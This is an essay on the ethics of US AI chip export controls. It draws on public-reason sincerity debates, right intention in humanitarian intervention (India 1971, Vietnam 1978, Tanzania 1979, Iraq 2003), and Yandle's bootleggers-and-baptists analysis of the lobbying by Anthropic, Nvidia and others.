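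Schwartzman later examined the motives of presidents in *Official Intentions and Political Legitimacy*, a chapter in a collection edited by Knight and Schwartzberg, using the travel ban as his case. The Supreme Court had asked only whether the order could rest on a plausible security justification. If legitimacy requires sincere justification, the president must also have believed that the security justification was sufficient.

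But a sincerity requirement of this kind doesn't rule out every pretext. An official might believe that the danger of AI-assisted weapons justifies a control, but sign it only because a chip company has promised him a job. If he cites the danger to hide that promise, his justification is a pretext because the danger wasn't his reason for signing, even though he believes what he says.

Condemning him requires a stricter standard. In *Motive Matters*, Neblo describes someone who opposes affirmative action out of a dislike of black people and would otherwise oppose it less strongly or not at all. This person may be able to recite the respectable arguments against affirmative action, but Neblo thinks we would still agree that this isn't a reasonable person engaged in public reason. He suggests that reasonable people disagree because of good reasons, and don't merely have good reasons to offer.

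Convergence theorists, such as Gerald Gaus, question why officials need to hold the reasons that justify a law. They think a law is publicly justified if each person has sufficient reason to accept it, even if those reasons differ. An American official might tell a Chinese counterpart that an uncontrollable AI would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. If her counterpart values that hold on power, this could give him a good reason to accept a control, and nobody is worse off because she doesn't value it herself.

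She doesn't have to deceive him, either, because she can openly say that she is arguing from his values. Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture and said it must be sincere and not manipulative. So on the convergence view, officials don't have to accept the reasons they offer, but she would still do wrong if she pretended to accept them.

Kogelmann and Stich, in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, even suggest that arguing from other people's convictions can help build trust. They start from the idea that people who are willing to act justly may hold back if they aren't sure others will do the same. Learning a rival's convictions well enough to argue from them takes some effort, which may be why Kogelmann and Stich compare such arguments to a blood oath.

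The convergence view may not justify the chip controls. A Chinese developer may have sufficient reason to accept a limit on dangerous AI work that binds everyone. It is much harder to find a reason, by his own standards, for him to accept a limit that doesn't bind his American competitors. If he has none, the control isn't publicly justified to him, whatever American officials believe.

How much sincerity matters may depend on why one wants public justification. Brinkmann suggests that if the point is to respect people by not coercing them in ways they couldn't accept, how the government treats them is mainly what matters, but that if the point is to form a community whose members can rely on one another's concern, what officials think matters too. The United States and its allies may form such a community, but the United States and China hardly do, so a Chinese company has to base its case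 on how Washington treats it, including whether Washington gives it a reason it can test.

A government may also find it easier to take responsibility for the reason it gives than to believe it. Chrisman's *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* argues that sincerity is valuable but that we shouldn't neglect a separate ideal, discursive integrity. For an export agency, an ideal of this kind might mean answering objections to its stated reason and changing the rule if the reason fails. Outsiders can check this without knowing what officials believe.

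### A permissible control from a government without the right to impose it

Suppose the November rule prevents a real attack and imposes only modest burdens, but the officials who wrote it understood the danger and cited it only to hide their wish to win customers for American cloud companies. Scanlon would still call the control permissible. Whether the US government also has legitimacy depends partly on what legitimacy is. Brinkmann notes that some philosophers take it to be a permission to coerce, and on that account a permissible control will usually be legitimate too. Most take it to be a right to rule, often understood as a right to obedience. On that account, a permissible control may lack legitimacy, because a government can be permitted to impose a control on people who have no duty to obey it.

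The Malaysian data-centre owner in that position can't complain that he lost a customer who was planning an attack. He had his own duty not to help such a customer, and he would share the blame if he helped them evade the rule. He also has no claim to more chips.

He can complain that Washington claimed a right to direct him when its officials weren't using their judgment for the purpose that might have given them that right. He therefore owes them no deference on questions he can't check, such as whether a particular customer is dangerous, though he would be foolish to ignore a credible warning. He can also complain that they hid the real reasons for their decision, so he couldn't contest them.

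A Chinese developer can make the second complaint as well, even if it never believed the safety justification. Only American citizens can add that officials betrayed their trust, and they can do so even if the control protects them.

The government could address these complaints by changing how it decides. The owner could reasonably demand the actual grounds for a refusal, review by someone with no stake in American cloud sales, and an end to the restriction once the stated danger has passed. If the government agreed to these demands and kept to them, he would have much less to complain about, even if some officials still hoped to win his customers.

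## Right intention and mixed motives in humanitarian intervention

A state that sends its army abroad to stop a massacre usually has other reasons too, and theorists of war have long argued about whether those reasons matter. Their debate is a useful precedent for the dispute over AI controls, because in both cases a powerful state claims to be protecting people and stands to gain from doing so. Humanitarian intervention is usually defined as the use of armed force across a border to prevent or end grave violations of human rights. The people at risk are not the intervening state's citizens, and their government has not agreed to the intervention.

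### What right intention requires

Just war theory, the main tradition of thought about when war is justified, sets conditions for going to war. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* lists six. A state needs a just cause, the proper authority and a right intention, and the war must be a last resort, be likely to succeed and do enough good to justify its harm. A just cause is a situation that warrants war, such as an invasion or a massacre. Right intention concerns what the state is trying to achieve in response. If a neighbouring ruler is slaughtering his own subjects, a king may have a just cause for invading, but he lacks the right intention if he invades to annex a province.

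Thomas Aquinas thought that a wicked intention could make a war unlawful even if its cause was just. He wanted rulers to fight for the sake of peace and to restrain evildoers, without greed or cruelty. Providence's *Right Intent* (2023) quotes Augustine's earlier list of the real evils of war, which includes revengeful cruelty and the lust for power. Both men ruled out certain aims, but neither list limits a ruler to a single aim. On one interpretation of this tradition, a state may have several motives as long as they don't include conquest, vengeance or control of another country's resources.

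Early writers also worried about pretexts. Nardin's *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention* (2000) describes how Pope Innocent IV allowed Christians to wage war on non-Christian peoples to enforce natural law. Innocent expected rulers to use this as an excuse for conquest, so he required them to get the pope's permission. Three centuries later, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria asked whether human sacrifice justified Spain's conquest of America. He accepted that the Spaniards could fight to protect the victims, but said they had to stop once they had done so and had no right to seize the Indians' property or overthrow their governments. Both safeguards could be applied without knowing a ruler's motives, since Innocent's gave the decision to the pope and Vitoria's limited what the ruler could gain.

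Nardin doesn't think a rescuer has to be admirable. As he puts it, a thief may save a drowning child. He takes a similar view of people who argue for rescue out of self-interest. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended the right to protect non-Christians from injury in a work that supported the Dutch East India Company's war against the Portuguese. Nardin thinks this may make readers suspicious of Grotius's motives but doesn't undermine his argument.

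### How much self-interest is too much?

The strictest reading of the right intention condition requires a humanitarian intervention to have purely humanitarian motives, a standard few if any wars would meet. Jeangène Vilmer (2007), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, thinks states shouldn't try to meet it, since a government that ignored its own citizens' interests would fail in its main responsibility. Chris Brown partly blames this standard on the word "humanitarian", which wrongly suggests that interveners must have pure motives.

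A more common view is that the humanitarian motive must be dominant. Kenneth Roth took this position in his Carnegie Council debate with Fernando Tesón, where he said that he didn't expect governments to act altruistically. Jeangène Vilmer argues that nobody can apply this test when it is needed:

1. To apply the test, one has to know which of a state's motives was strongest.
2. When other people have to decide whether to support an intervention, they have only the state's word about this.
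3. A state that was using the rescue as a pretext would give the same assurances as a sincere one.
4. So the test can't tell them apart in time.

He compares the state to someone who offers you help, admits that he will benefit, and insists that he came mainly for your sake. Historians with access to the archives may eventually learn the state's main motive, but only after the war is over.

The second premise is too strong. Outsiders can often see how many troops a government is sending, what it plans to do afterwards and how it has behaved before. This evidence won't make them certain, but they are rarely certain about anything else in a war either. Still, ranking motives is harder than finding out whether a motive was present. One might have good evidence that a government both cared about refugees and wanted to weaken a rival, and still not know which mattered more.

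Other theorists try to guarantee good motives indirectly, by requiring that several states take part or that the victims or neighbouring countries consent. Jeangène Vilmer doubts that these requirements work. States can join an intervention because they all expect to gain, as he thinks America's partners in Iraq did. Victims can welcome a selfish rescuer, so their consent is weak evidence of the rescuer's motives. Neighbouring countries have interests of their own, which a powerful state can influence with money or weapons.

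Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), requires only that humanitarian concern be one of the state's motives, not that it be the strongest. Nicholas Wheeler, in *Saving Strangers* (2000), drops this requirement. He thinks an intervener's motives disqualify an intervention only if those motives, or the means the intervener uses, undermine the humanitarian result. Suppose a government invades purely to obtain a naval base and ends a massacre in the process. Walzer wouldn't call this a humanitarian intervention, but Wheeler could. Jeangène Vilmer's own proposal is close to Wheeler's, since he accepts any self-interested motive that doesn't conflict with the victims' interests.

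Tesón also lets motives vary, but like Mill he requires the right intention. In his Carnegie Council essay, someone who takes a slave from his master to keep him as a slave does not count as a rescuer, but someone who frees him so that he can repay a loan does. Tesón even considers the liberation justified when someone overthrows a tyrant and sets up a democracy as part of a plan to steal the tyrant's fortune, though others may punish the thief and return the money.

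Bellamy (2004), in *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, also draws on the just war tradition to argue that intentions are vital to legitimacy. Frowe (2014) rejects this in *Judging armed humanitarian intervention*. She thinks an intervention is permissible if it meets two conditions:

- There is a sound justification, roughly that only proportionate military force can avert serious and widespread violations of rights.
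- One can reasonably expect the interveners' actions to help.

Frowe thinks that views centred on motives or intentions put the intervener's character ahead of the people who need help. She still allows that intentions may sometimes affect permissibility, but denies that imperfect ones make it impermissible to avert great suffering. *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition* (2016) goes further and recommends dropping the condition because it adds nothing essential to judgments about war.

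On both Frowe's and Scanlon's accounts, motives can still be evidence of what an agent will do. For example, a government that wants a naval base may protect the harbour and leave the villages unprotected.

### Three wars that ended mass killing

Philosophers often discuss three wars from the 1970s. In March 1971, the Pakistani army began killing large numbers of people in East Pakistan, where most of the population was Bengali. Estimates of the dead range from about 300,000 to 3 million, and some ten million people fled to India. India trained Bengali guerrillas, and after Pakistan bombed Indian airfields in December, it launched a full invasion. India's ambassador told the UN Security Council that his country had the purest of motives, though India also appealed to self-defence and the burden of the refugees. The war broke up India's main rival and allowed India to send the refugees home.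 The army's killings stopped, East Pakistan became Bangladesh, and Indian troops left within months. But the Urdu-speaking minority, many of whom had sided with Pakistan, suffered reprisals.

The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in 1975 and caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people, about a fifth of the population or more. They also raided villages in Vietnam, which invaded in December 1978 and captured Phnom Penh within two weeks. Vietnam said that it was defending its border and that Cambodian rebels had overthrown their own government; it did not present the invasion as a humanitarian rescue. It gained a friendly neighbour and kept troops there until 1989. The mass killing ended, but Cambodians went on to live through hunger, occupation and a long civil war.

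Idi Amin's government in Uganda had killed perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 people when his troops seized a strip of Tanzania in late 1978. Tanzania drove them out, then marched on with Ugandan exiles and took Kampala the following April. President Julius Nyerere distinguished Tanzania's war of self-defence from the Ugandans' own war against Amin. Tanzania got rid of a hostile neighbour but took no territory, and the war severely strained the poor country's finances. Amin's killings stopped, but his predecessor, Milton Obote, returned to power after a disputed election in 1980, and many more Ugandans died in the civil war that followed.

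The table applies the rival readings to these wars. Most of the verdicts are tentative, because the evidence about motives is incomplete.

| What the reading requires | India, 1971 | Vietnam, 1978–79 | Tanzania, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humanitarian motives | No | No | No |
| A dominant humanitarian motive | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Some humanitarian motive (Walzer) | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
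| A good result that self-interest didn't spoil (Wheeler) | Yes | Yes for ending the killing, doubtful for the occupation | Yes, though peace didn't last |
| An intention to liberate (Tesón) | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
| A sound justification and a reasonable expectation of help (Frowe) | Yes | Yes for removing the Khmer Rouge | Yes |

Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia is the hardest case for anyone who requires a good motive. Wheeler counts it as humanitarian, but Tesón has doubts because Vietnam replaced Pol Pot's regime with a harsh dictatorship of its own. Someone who insists on good motives could say that self-defence justified the invasion, whether or not it was humanitarian. But suppose the Khmer Rouge had never attacked Vietnam, and Vietnam had invaded only to gain influence. It is hard to believe that Vietnam should then have stayed out while the killing went on. It is more plausible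 that Vietnam was right to remove the Khmer Rouge but needed a separate justification for staying ten years, which is roughly how Vitoria would have treated the case.

These wars show that a self-interested state can save a great many people, but they don't show what follows when a government uses a rescue to hide its real aim. India may have exaggerated the purity of its motives, but it didn't invent the massacre or its concern about the refugees. Vietnam and Tanzania hardly relied on humanitarian reasons.

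### Tesón and Nardin on Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq raised the question of pretext more directly. The United States and its allies said they were going to war mainly because of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. In his Carnegie Council essay, Tesón argued that humanitarian reasons justified the war anyway.

Tesón began with the objection that the coalition had given a different reason. Suppose someone frees a hostage and later says, mistakenly and unreasonably, that he did it because the captor was threatening his own life. Tesón thinks the rescue is still justified, even though the rescuer gave the wrong reason. Grimes (2019), in *Elusive Intentions*, similarly warns just war scholars against assuming that nations intend what their leaders say they intend.

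Tesón then offered two humanitarian rationales. The "narrow" one was that the coalition intended to depose Saddam Hussein and free Iraqis from tyranny. The "grand" one was that it hoped to make the United States safer by spreading liberal government through the Middle East and beyond. He classed this hope as a motive because Iraqis would be free even if the United States did not become safer.

Nardin replied that overthrowing a tyrant is different from rescuing people from a massacre. He thought humanitarian intervention should stop atrocities that are under way or about to happen, whereas Tesón focused on the character of the regime. Iraq's worst massacres were in the past. Nardin found the grand rationale even less humanitarian, since a war for American security would help Iraqis only incidentally. The heavy use of firepower in cities and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib also suggested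 to him that something other than concern for Iraqis was driving the war.

Tesón had already argued that a rule allowing intervention only during ongoing atrocities would reward murderers who finished quickly. *Of Tyrants and Empires* (Tesón, 2005) added that he supported intervention only against severe tyranny, not ordinary oppression. He also said the coalition had taken special care to avoid civilian deaths during the invasion, and he blamed most of the later deaths on the insurgency.

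They also disagreed about who should decide. Nardin thought Tesón was replacing international law with American judgment, and he considered it imperial for a dominant state to exempt itself from rules it expects others to follow. Tesón didn't think the UN Security Council deserved that much deference, because some of its members were tyrannies. He was willing to accept the label "humanitarian imperialist". At the Carnegie Council debate, he said a world with one beneficial superpower was better than a world of dictatorships in which no state dominated.

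Tesón was right that a government can give a bad reason for an act that a good reason would justify. But his distinction between intention and motive supports his case less than he suggests. If the United States freed Iraqis as a means to its own security, it intended to free them, and any other state that found a rescue useful would also intend it. Requiring right intention excludes interveners who plan to oppress the people they free, but it doesn't settle the questions Nardin was pressing, which were whether the tyranny was severe enough to justify intervention and whether Washington had the right to decide.

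The distinction also does not make self-interest harmless in practice. In his essay, Tesón argues that a war's justification depends partly on its success, and he accepts that the humanitarian case would fail if the strategy did. By October 2005 he was saying that the United States had "botched it", although he still thought the invasion had been justified when it began. If Roth was right that a stronger humanitarian purpose would have led to better planning, the motives he criticised contributed to the failure.

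### Intentions that the people helped could endorse

*Intending war rightly* (2016) offers an account of right intention that doesn't depend on altruism. It rejects four traditional accounts because they rest on private reasons, and proposes that right intentions are public intentions. An intention is right only if it meets a condition on each side:

- The group that the intervener is supposed to help can endorse the intervener's motives.
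- The intervener can endorse the opportunities that the intervention gives that group.

India seems to pass this test. Bengalis could endorse its wish to send the refugees home, and probably its wish to weaken Pakistan as well. India could endorse their opportunity to govern themselves. Cambodians could endorse Vietnam's wish for a quiet border, but they had much less reason to endorse its wish to control their government. Vietnam also seems to have been unwilling to let them choose a government that opposed it.

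In Iraq, the second condition would have required Washington to accept that free Iraqis might elect a government friendly to Iran. This test is more demanding than asking whether American officials sincerely liked democracy.

It can be hard to find out what people living under a tyranny would endorse. Jeangène Vilmer notes that when Saddam's statue fell in Baghdad, CNN showed Iraqis dancing, while Al Jazeera showed men upset to see an American flag over its face. An intervening government can choose the pictures that suit it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* suggests deliberative polling, in which a small representative group discusses a question before giving its opinion. The organisers might have to bring participants across the border, but this would cost little compared with a war.

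The test in the public-intentions account is whether a group could endorse the intervener's motives. Where no poll is possible, one can still apply it by considering what the group would gain and lose if the intervener acted on those motives. Secrecy is a bad sign, though, because a government that hides a motive from the people it says it is helping may well suspect that they would reject it.

### From armies to export licences

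An export control uses no armed force, so a much smaller benefit can justify it than a war needs. If it was permissible for Vietnam to invade Cambodia for largely selfish reasons, it is presumably permissible for the United States to refuse to sell chips for similar reasons. If self-interest alone doesn't make a justified rescue wrong, it shouldn't make a justified chip control wrong either.

The analogy is less helpful for deciding whether a control is justified. By 1978 the Khmer Rouge had already killed more than a million people, whereas the AI catastrophe that a chip control is supposed to prevent hasn't happened. If it never does, supporters can credit the control, while sceptics can say that there was never much danger. Wheeler's test, which depends on the result, would then be very hard to apply. Frowe's second condition works better because it concerns what one can reasonably expect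 beforehand.

Nardin would allow an army to act before a massacre begins, but only if there is evidence that it is imminent. The same rule would exclude most chip controls, because hardly anyone can show that a particular AI catastrophe is about to happen. But a measure milder than military force may not need such an urgent threat, just as a town can ban fireworks in a dry summer before there is any sign of fire.

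With a chip control, there are also no identified victims asking for rescue. Many Bengalis wanted India's help, so observers could compare India's actions with their wishes. Nobody knows who would die in an AI-assisted attack, so Jeangène Vilmer's test has to compare American self-interest with a general interest in preventing one. The two would conflict if Washington let a company sell chips to a dangerous buyer for revenue, or encouraged its own developers to use their lead to race further ahead. But a general interest in safety is compatible with many policies, including an agreement that restricted American developers too. It is therefore much easier to show that a control doesn't conflict with safety than to show that safety requires it.

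In a humanitarian intervention, the army usually fights one group to protect another, whereas a chip control can restrict and protect the same people. A Chinese engineer who can't buy American chips would also be in danger if someone released an engineered virus or if developers lost control of a powerful AI system. The public-intentions account is useful here because he could endorse Washington's wish to prevent these disasters, and perhaps its wish for more time to do safety research, but hardly a wish to keep China behind no matter what precautions China took.

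The other condition is that American officials would have to accept a China that was both safe and technologically strong, because a control that protects the engineer also leaves him and his country the opportunity to prosper and compete. If officials would refuse chips even to Chinese companies that passed reliable inspections, they are not treating the engineer as someone they are trying to help.

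The account applies less to controls meant to stop the Chinese government from attacking the United States. Washington does not claim to protect the engineer with such controls, so self-defence is the better comparison. Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reasons are of this kind. The debate about humanitarian intervention therefore applies more directly to advocates who say that chip controls protect everyone.

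Vitoria's limit applies to both kinds of control. A rescuer needs a new justification to become a conqueror, and a government likewise needs one to keep a safety control for its commercial value once the danger has passed. Critics objected on similar grounds to the 2011 intervention in Libya, when NATO moved from protecting civilians to helping overthrow the government. Innocent IV's remedy is harder to copy, because the United States and China have no common authority that could decide when a control has served its purpose.

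## Bootleggers and Baptists: coalitions of safety advocates and interested parties

A regulation usually has a coalition behind it, and some members may want it for its stated purpose while others want it for the money. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave such coalitions their usual name. Yandle, an economist, had come to Washington to review costly regulations. He expected industry to welcome his help in getting rid of them, but found that some companies feared losing them.

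His explanation drew on laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists supplied a public argument that no bootlegger could make, and regulators were content because the law was easy to administer.

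Yandle's later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), also predicts what such laws will contain. Bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. A ban on drinking on Sundays might suit the Baptists even better than a ban on selling, but the bootleggers would lose their customers. So if both groups influence the law, we should expect it to restrict sales rather than drinking.

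### Why coal producers wanted scrubbers

Yandle's best illustration is the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which contributes to acid rain. A utility building a new plant could reduce these emissions by burning low-sulphur coal, much of it from the western states, or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. The amendments required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing scrubbers.

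A utility that had to pay for a scrubber anyway had much less reason to ship in cleaner coal from the West, so producers of high-sulphur coal in the East and Midwest kept their customers. In *An Acid Test for Congress?* (1984), Robert Crandall describes how these producers' representatives in Congress joined with environmentalists and with people who wanted to stop factories from leaving old industrial regions. He cites an official estimate that the scrubber requirement would raise electricity rates by up to 11 per cent in the fast-growing Southwest, but by only 0.3 per cent in the industrial Midwest.

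Environmentalists had their own reason to like scrubbers, since a utility can't fake installing a $200 million machine. Crandall thinks they made a bad bargain. Scrubbers often broke down, and because they made new plants more expensive, utilities kept their dirty old boilers running longer. He cites a 1979 study in which a stricter scrubbing requirement increased both costs and total emissions, even assuming every scrubber worked perfectly.

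The best-known attack on the policy is Ackerman and Hassler's book *Clean coal/dirty air* (1981), whose subtitle calls the policy a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". Smith and Randle defended the policy in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), a reply to an earlier article by Ackerman and Hassler. Smith worked for the Environmental Protection Agency and Randle had recently left it, though they wrote in a private capacity. They pointed out that the agency had proposed a strict version in 1978 but adopted a more flexible one in 1979, which let plants that burned low-sulphur coal remove a smaller share of their sulphur, using a cheaper kind of scrubber.

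According to the projections they cite, the final standard would save $34 billion in capital costs compared with the proposal. It would also reduce emissions in every region compared with the standard it replaced, by 14 per cent nationally in 1995. They also thought it did about as well as a strict uniform limit without a scrubbing requirement, within the model's margin of error. A federal appeals court upheld the standard.

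The coal producers' influence on the law is fairly clear, but how much harm it did is disputed. Smith and Randle were defending a rule that their own agency had softened, and their case depended on the cheaper scrubbers working as well as projected. Still, they were right to defend the rule by comparing it with the alternatives, and their critics had to answer with the same kind of comparison.

### Who wants chip controls and who doesn't

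*Export Controls Are AI Safety* supports chip controls and replies to Zilan Qian's argument that people shouldn't call them AI safety. It names several groups in the coalition behind the controls. Safety researchers want fewer actors to be able to build dangerous systems. China hawks regard China as an enemy or an unethical state, and protectionists want to shield American business. AI developers with Chinese competitors also belong on the list. The table lists these groups alongside the main opponents of the controls.

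| Group | Its public argument | Its material stake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Controls slow the spread of dangerous AI and may buy time | Usually small, though some work for AI developers |
| China hawks | Computing power strengthens a hostile state | Mostly political |
| Protectionists | American technology should benefit American industry | Sales and jobs in the industries they favour |
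| AI developers with Chinese rivals | A lead protects democracies and leaves time for safety | Weaker competitors and more chips for themselves |
| Chip sellers | Bans push China to build its own chips | Sales |
| Advocates of open models | Restrictions concentrate power and drive risky uses out of sight | None for some, investments for others |

American AI developers stand to gain from limits on chip exports. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) notes that 100 of 103 models made by Chinese developers in the previous year were trained on American hardware, so a chip sold to China can help a competitor. American developers are also short of chips, and they might be able to buy the ones Nvidia can't sell abroad.

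A restriction on supply can benefit anyone who already has a supply, and Yandle offers a good parallel. In the early 1990s, rules protecting the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so much that it gained much more than it lost.

Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a less direct interest in chips. Many of the most capable open models are Chinese, so a control that slows Chinese developers may leave other countries with fewer models to build on. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the moral case for these countries in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative deepens dependence on foreign companies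 and drives demand towards smugglers and unmonitored providers. He still supports some controls, since he wants safeguards built into the chips themselves.

The opposing coalition therefore has its own Baptists. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of Yandle's theory, also applies it to deregulation and finds that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations. Under Trump, the winning argument for selling chips has been that other countries should depend on American technology. AI Frontiers quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan equating victory in the AI race with market share.

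### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic has been the most prominent AI developer in favour of controls. In spring 2025, it asked the government to tighten the AI Diffusion Rule by letting a middle tier of countries buy fewer chips without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. It cited both national security and "economic prosperity". Nvidia replied that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling 'tall tales'* (2025). Anthropic's executives returned to Washington that September to press for export controls and national transparency rules, as Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025) reports.

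Nvidia got much of what it wanted in December 2025, when Trump approved sales of its H200 chip to China. Lawfare attributes his reversal to months of pressure from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In an interview the following month, Amodei called the sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

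The dispute then moved to Congress, where the Senate added three bills to its version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that all three have sponsors from both parties. The White House has helped draft parts of them but hasn't endorsed them.

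In September 2026, Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the administration to get the AI Overwatch provisions removed and the Chip Security Act changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* (2026), which relies on a Politico report. By December, Nvidia had softened its position. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says Nvidia would require some foreign cloud providers to use its chip-location technology and was open to some limits on sales to American adversaries.

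The companies on the two sides spend similar amounts on lobbying. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, though Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) warns that the companies used different accounting methods. Nvidia's spending grew fastest, from $640,000 in all of 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. These totals cover many subjects, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that listing a bill in a filing doesn't show whether the company supports it.

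A company's type of business doesn't determine which side it is on, either. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* (2026) points out that the bills could hurt OpenAI and Microsoft, which want to build data centres overseas. The Match Act could eventually help Nvidia by making it harder for Chinese companies to produce competing chips. Anthropic supports controls on chips, but in June 2026 the administration used export controls to cut off access to its leading models, then withdrew the order within three weeks.

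### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

The charge was reasonable at the time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and licensing is an obvious way to keep competitors out. But Andreessen had interests too. His firm invests in start-ups that might have needed those licences, and it registered to lobby for the first time that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

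Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself rather than the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found that they were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The experts most often said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, which is harder to detect than a campaign donation.

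Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the fear of losing to China now serves companies that want to avoid oversight. On his account, the security argument for deregulation gives these companies the kind of public justification that Baptists gave bootleggers. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly says that AI companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026).

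The companies are divided, though. In 2025, Anthropic lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Albergotti (2025) says in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that this annoyed White House officials. Anthropic then endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei answered that the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

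SB 53 puts the heavier burden on established companies, which is a good answer to Andreessen's version of the charge. The scrubber rule, by contrast, was strict with new plants and lenient with old ones. Andreessen's firm acknowledged that the law made some allowance for start-ups, but still thought regulating how models are developed would entrench the largest companies over time. That could happen if a growing company had to adopt expensive practices that its competitors had designed around their own operations.

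The answer is weaker against the worry that Wei's experts expressed. A company might support a mild law because it fears a harsher one. SB 53 largely lets developers write the safety plans they must follow, so a critic could call the law capture even though it burdens only large companies. The merit of that criticism depends on what a stricter law would have achieved and whether it could have passed.

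### Judging a rule by its backers

Critics of the chip controls often argue as follows:

1. The controls have backers who profit from them.
2. A rule whose backers profit from it serves those backers rather than the public.
3. So the controls are not really about safety, and the United States has no right to impose them.

Yandle's theory counts against the second premise. He thinks lasting social regulation needs both bootleggers and Baptists, because moral appeals and money each tend to fail alone. If so, good rules that last will have bootleggers too. Suppose that 95 per cent of bad rules and 90 per cent of good ones have backers who profit from them. Someone who thought a rule equally likely to be good or bad, and then learned that a backer profits from it, should raise the probability that it is bad only from 50 per cent to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent.

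If Anthropic's profit discredits a control, Nvidia's profit also discredits the decision to lift it. Washington has to either keep the control or lift it, so it can't choose on that basis. HeadTopics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at close to $3 trillion when its shares began trading, and Infobae puts Nvidia at about $6 trillion, so either company has enough at stake to explain almost any amount of lobbying.

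Supporters of regulation make the same mistake in reverse. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's lobbying makes this hard to believe, and even if it were true, it wouldn't show that any particular regulation was good.

Another example followed reports in November 2026 linking Huang to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing rejects. Several lawmakers cited the scandal in support of all three bills. The scandal is relevant to the Chip Security Act because investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. It has much less to do with whether a Dutch company should sell chipmaking machines there.

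Even when a rule benefits its backers, they may not be the reason it exists. The Wire China describes how Biden's officials prepared the first chip controls because they thought America's lead in AI was critical to national security, although they knew the controls might hurt Nvidia. The officials didn't need to be lobbied to want that lead. This doesn't show that they were right to want it, but it suggests that critics are objecting to a government strategy rather than a corporate plot.

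### When the suspicion is sound

A coalition becomes evidence against a rule when the rule's terms serve a backer's interest better than they address the danger. Suppose such terms appear in 60 per cent of bad rules and 15 per cent of good ones. Someone who initially thought the rule equally likely to be good or bad should, after finding such terms in it, put the chance that it is bad at 60/(60 + 15), or 80 per cent.

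In the scrubber case, the suspicious term was the requirement to use scrubbers even with coal that was already fairly clean. Scrubbing was not the best way to clean the air, so Congress's choice needs explaining, and knowing who gained helps to explain it.

Yandle lists other terms that should attract attention, including exemptions for existing producers and rules that require a particular technology instead of a particular result. A company that holds a patent on the required technology will prefer such a rule. In the Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, a requirement that sellers be able to locate their chips would fit the danger of smuggling. But if only Nvidia's system could satisfy the final text, AMD would have good reason to suspect Nvidia's influence.

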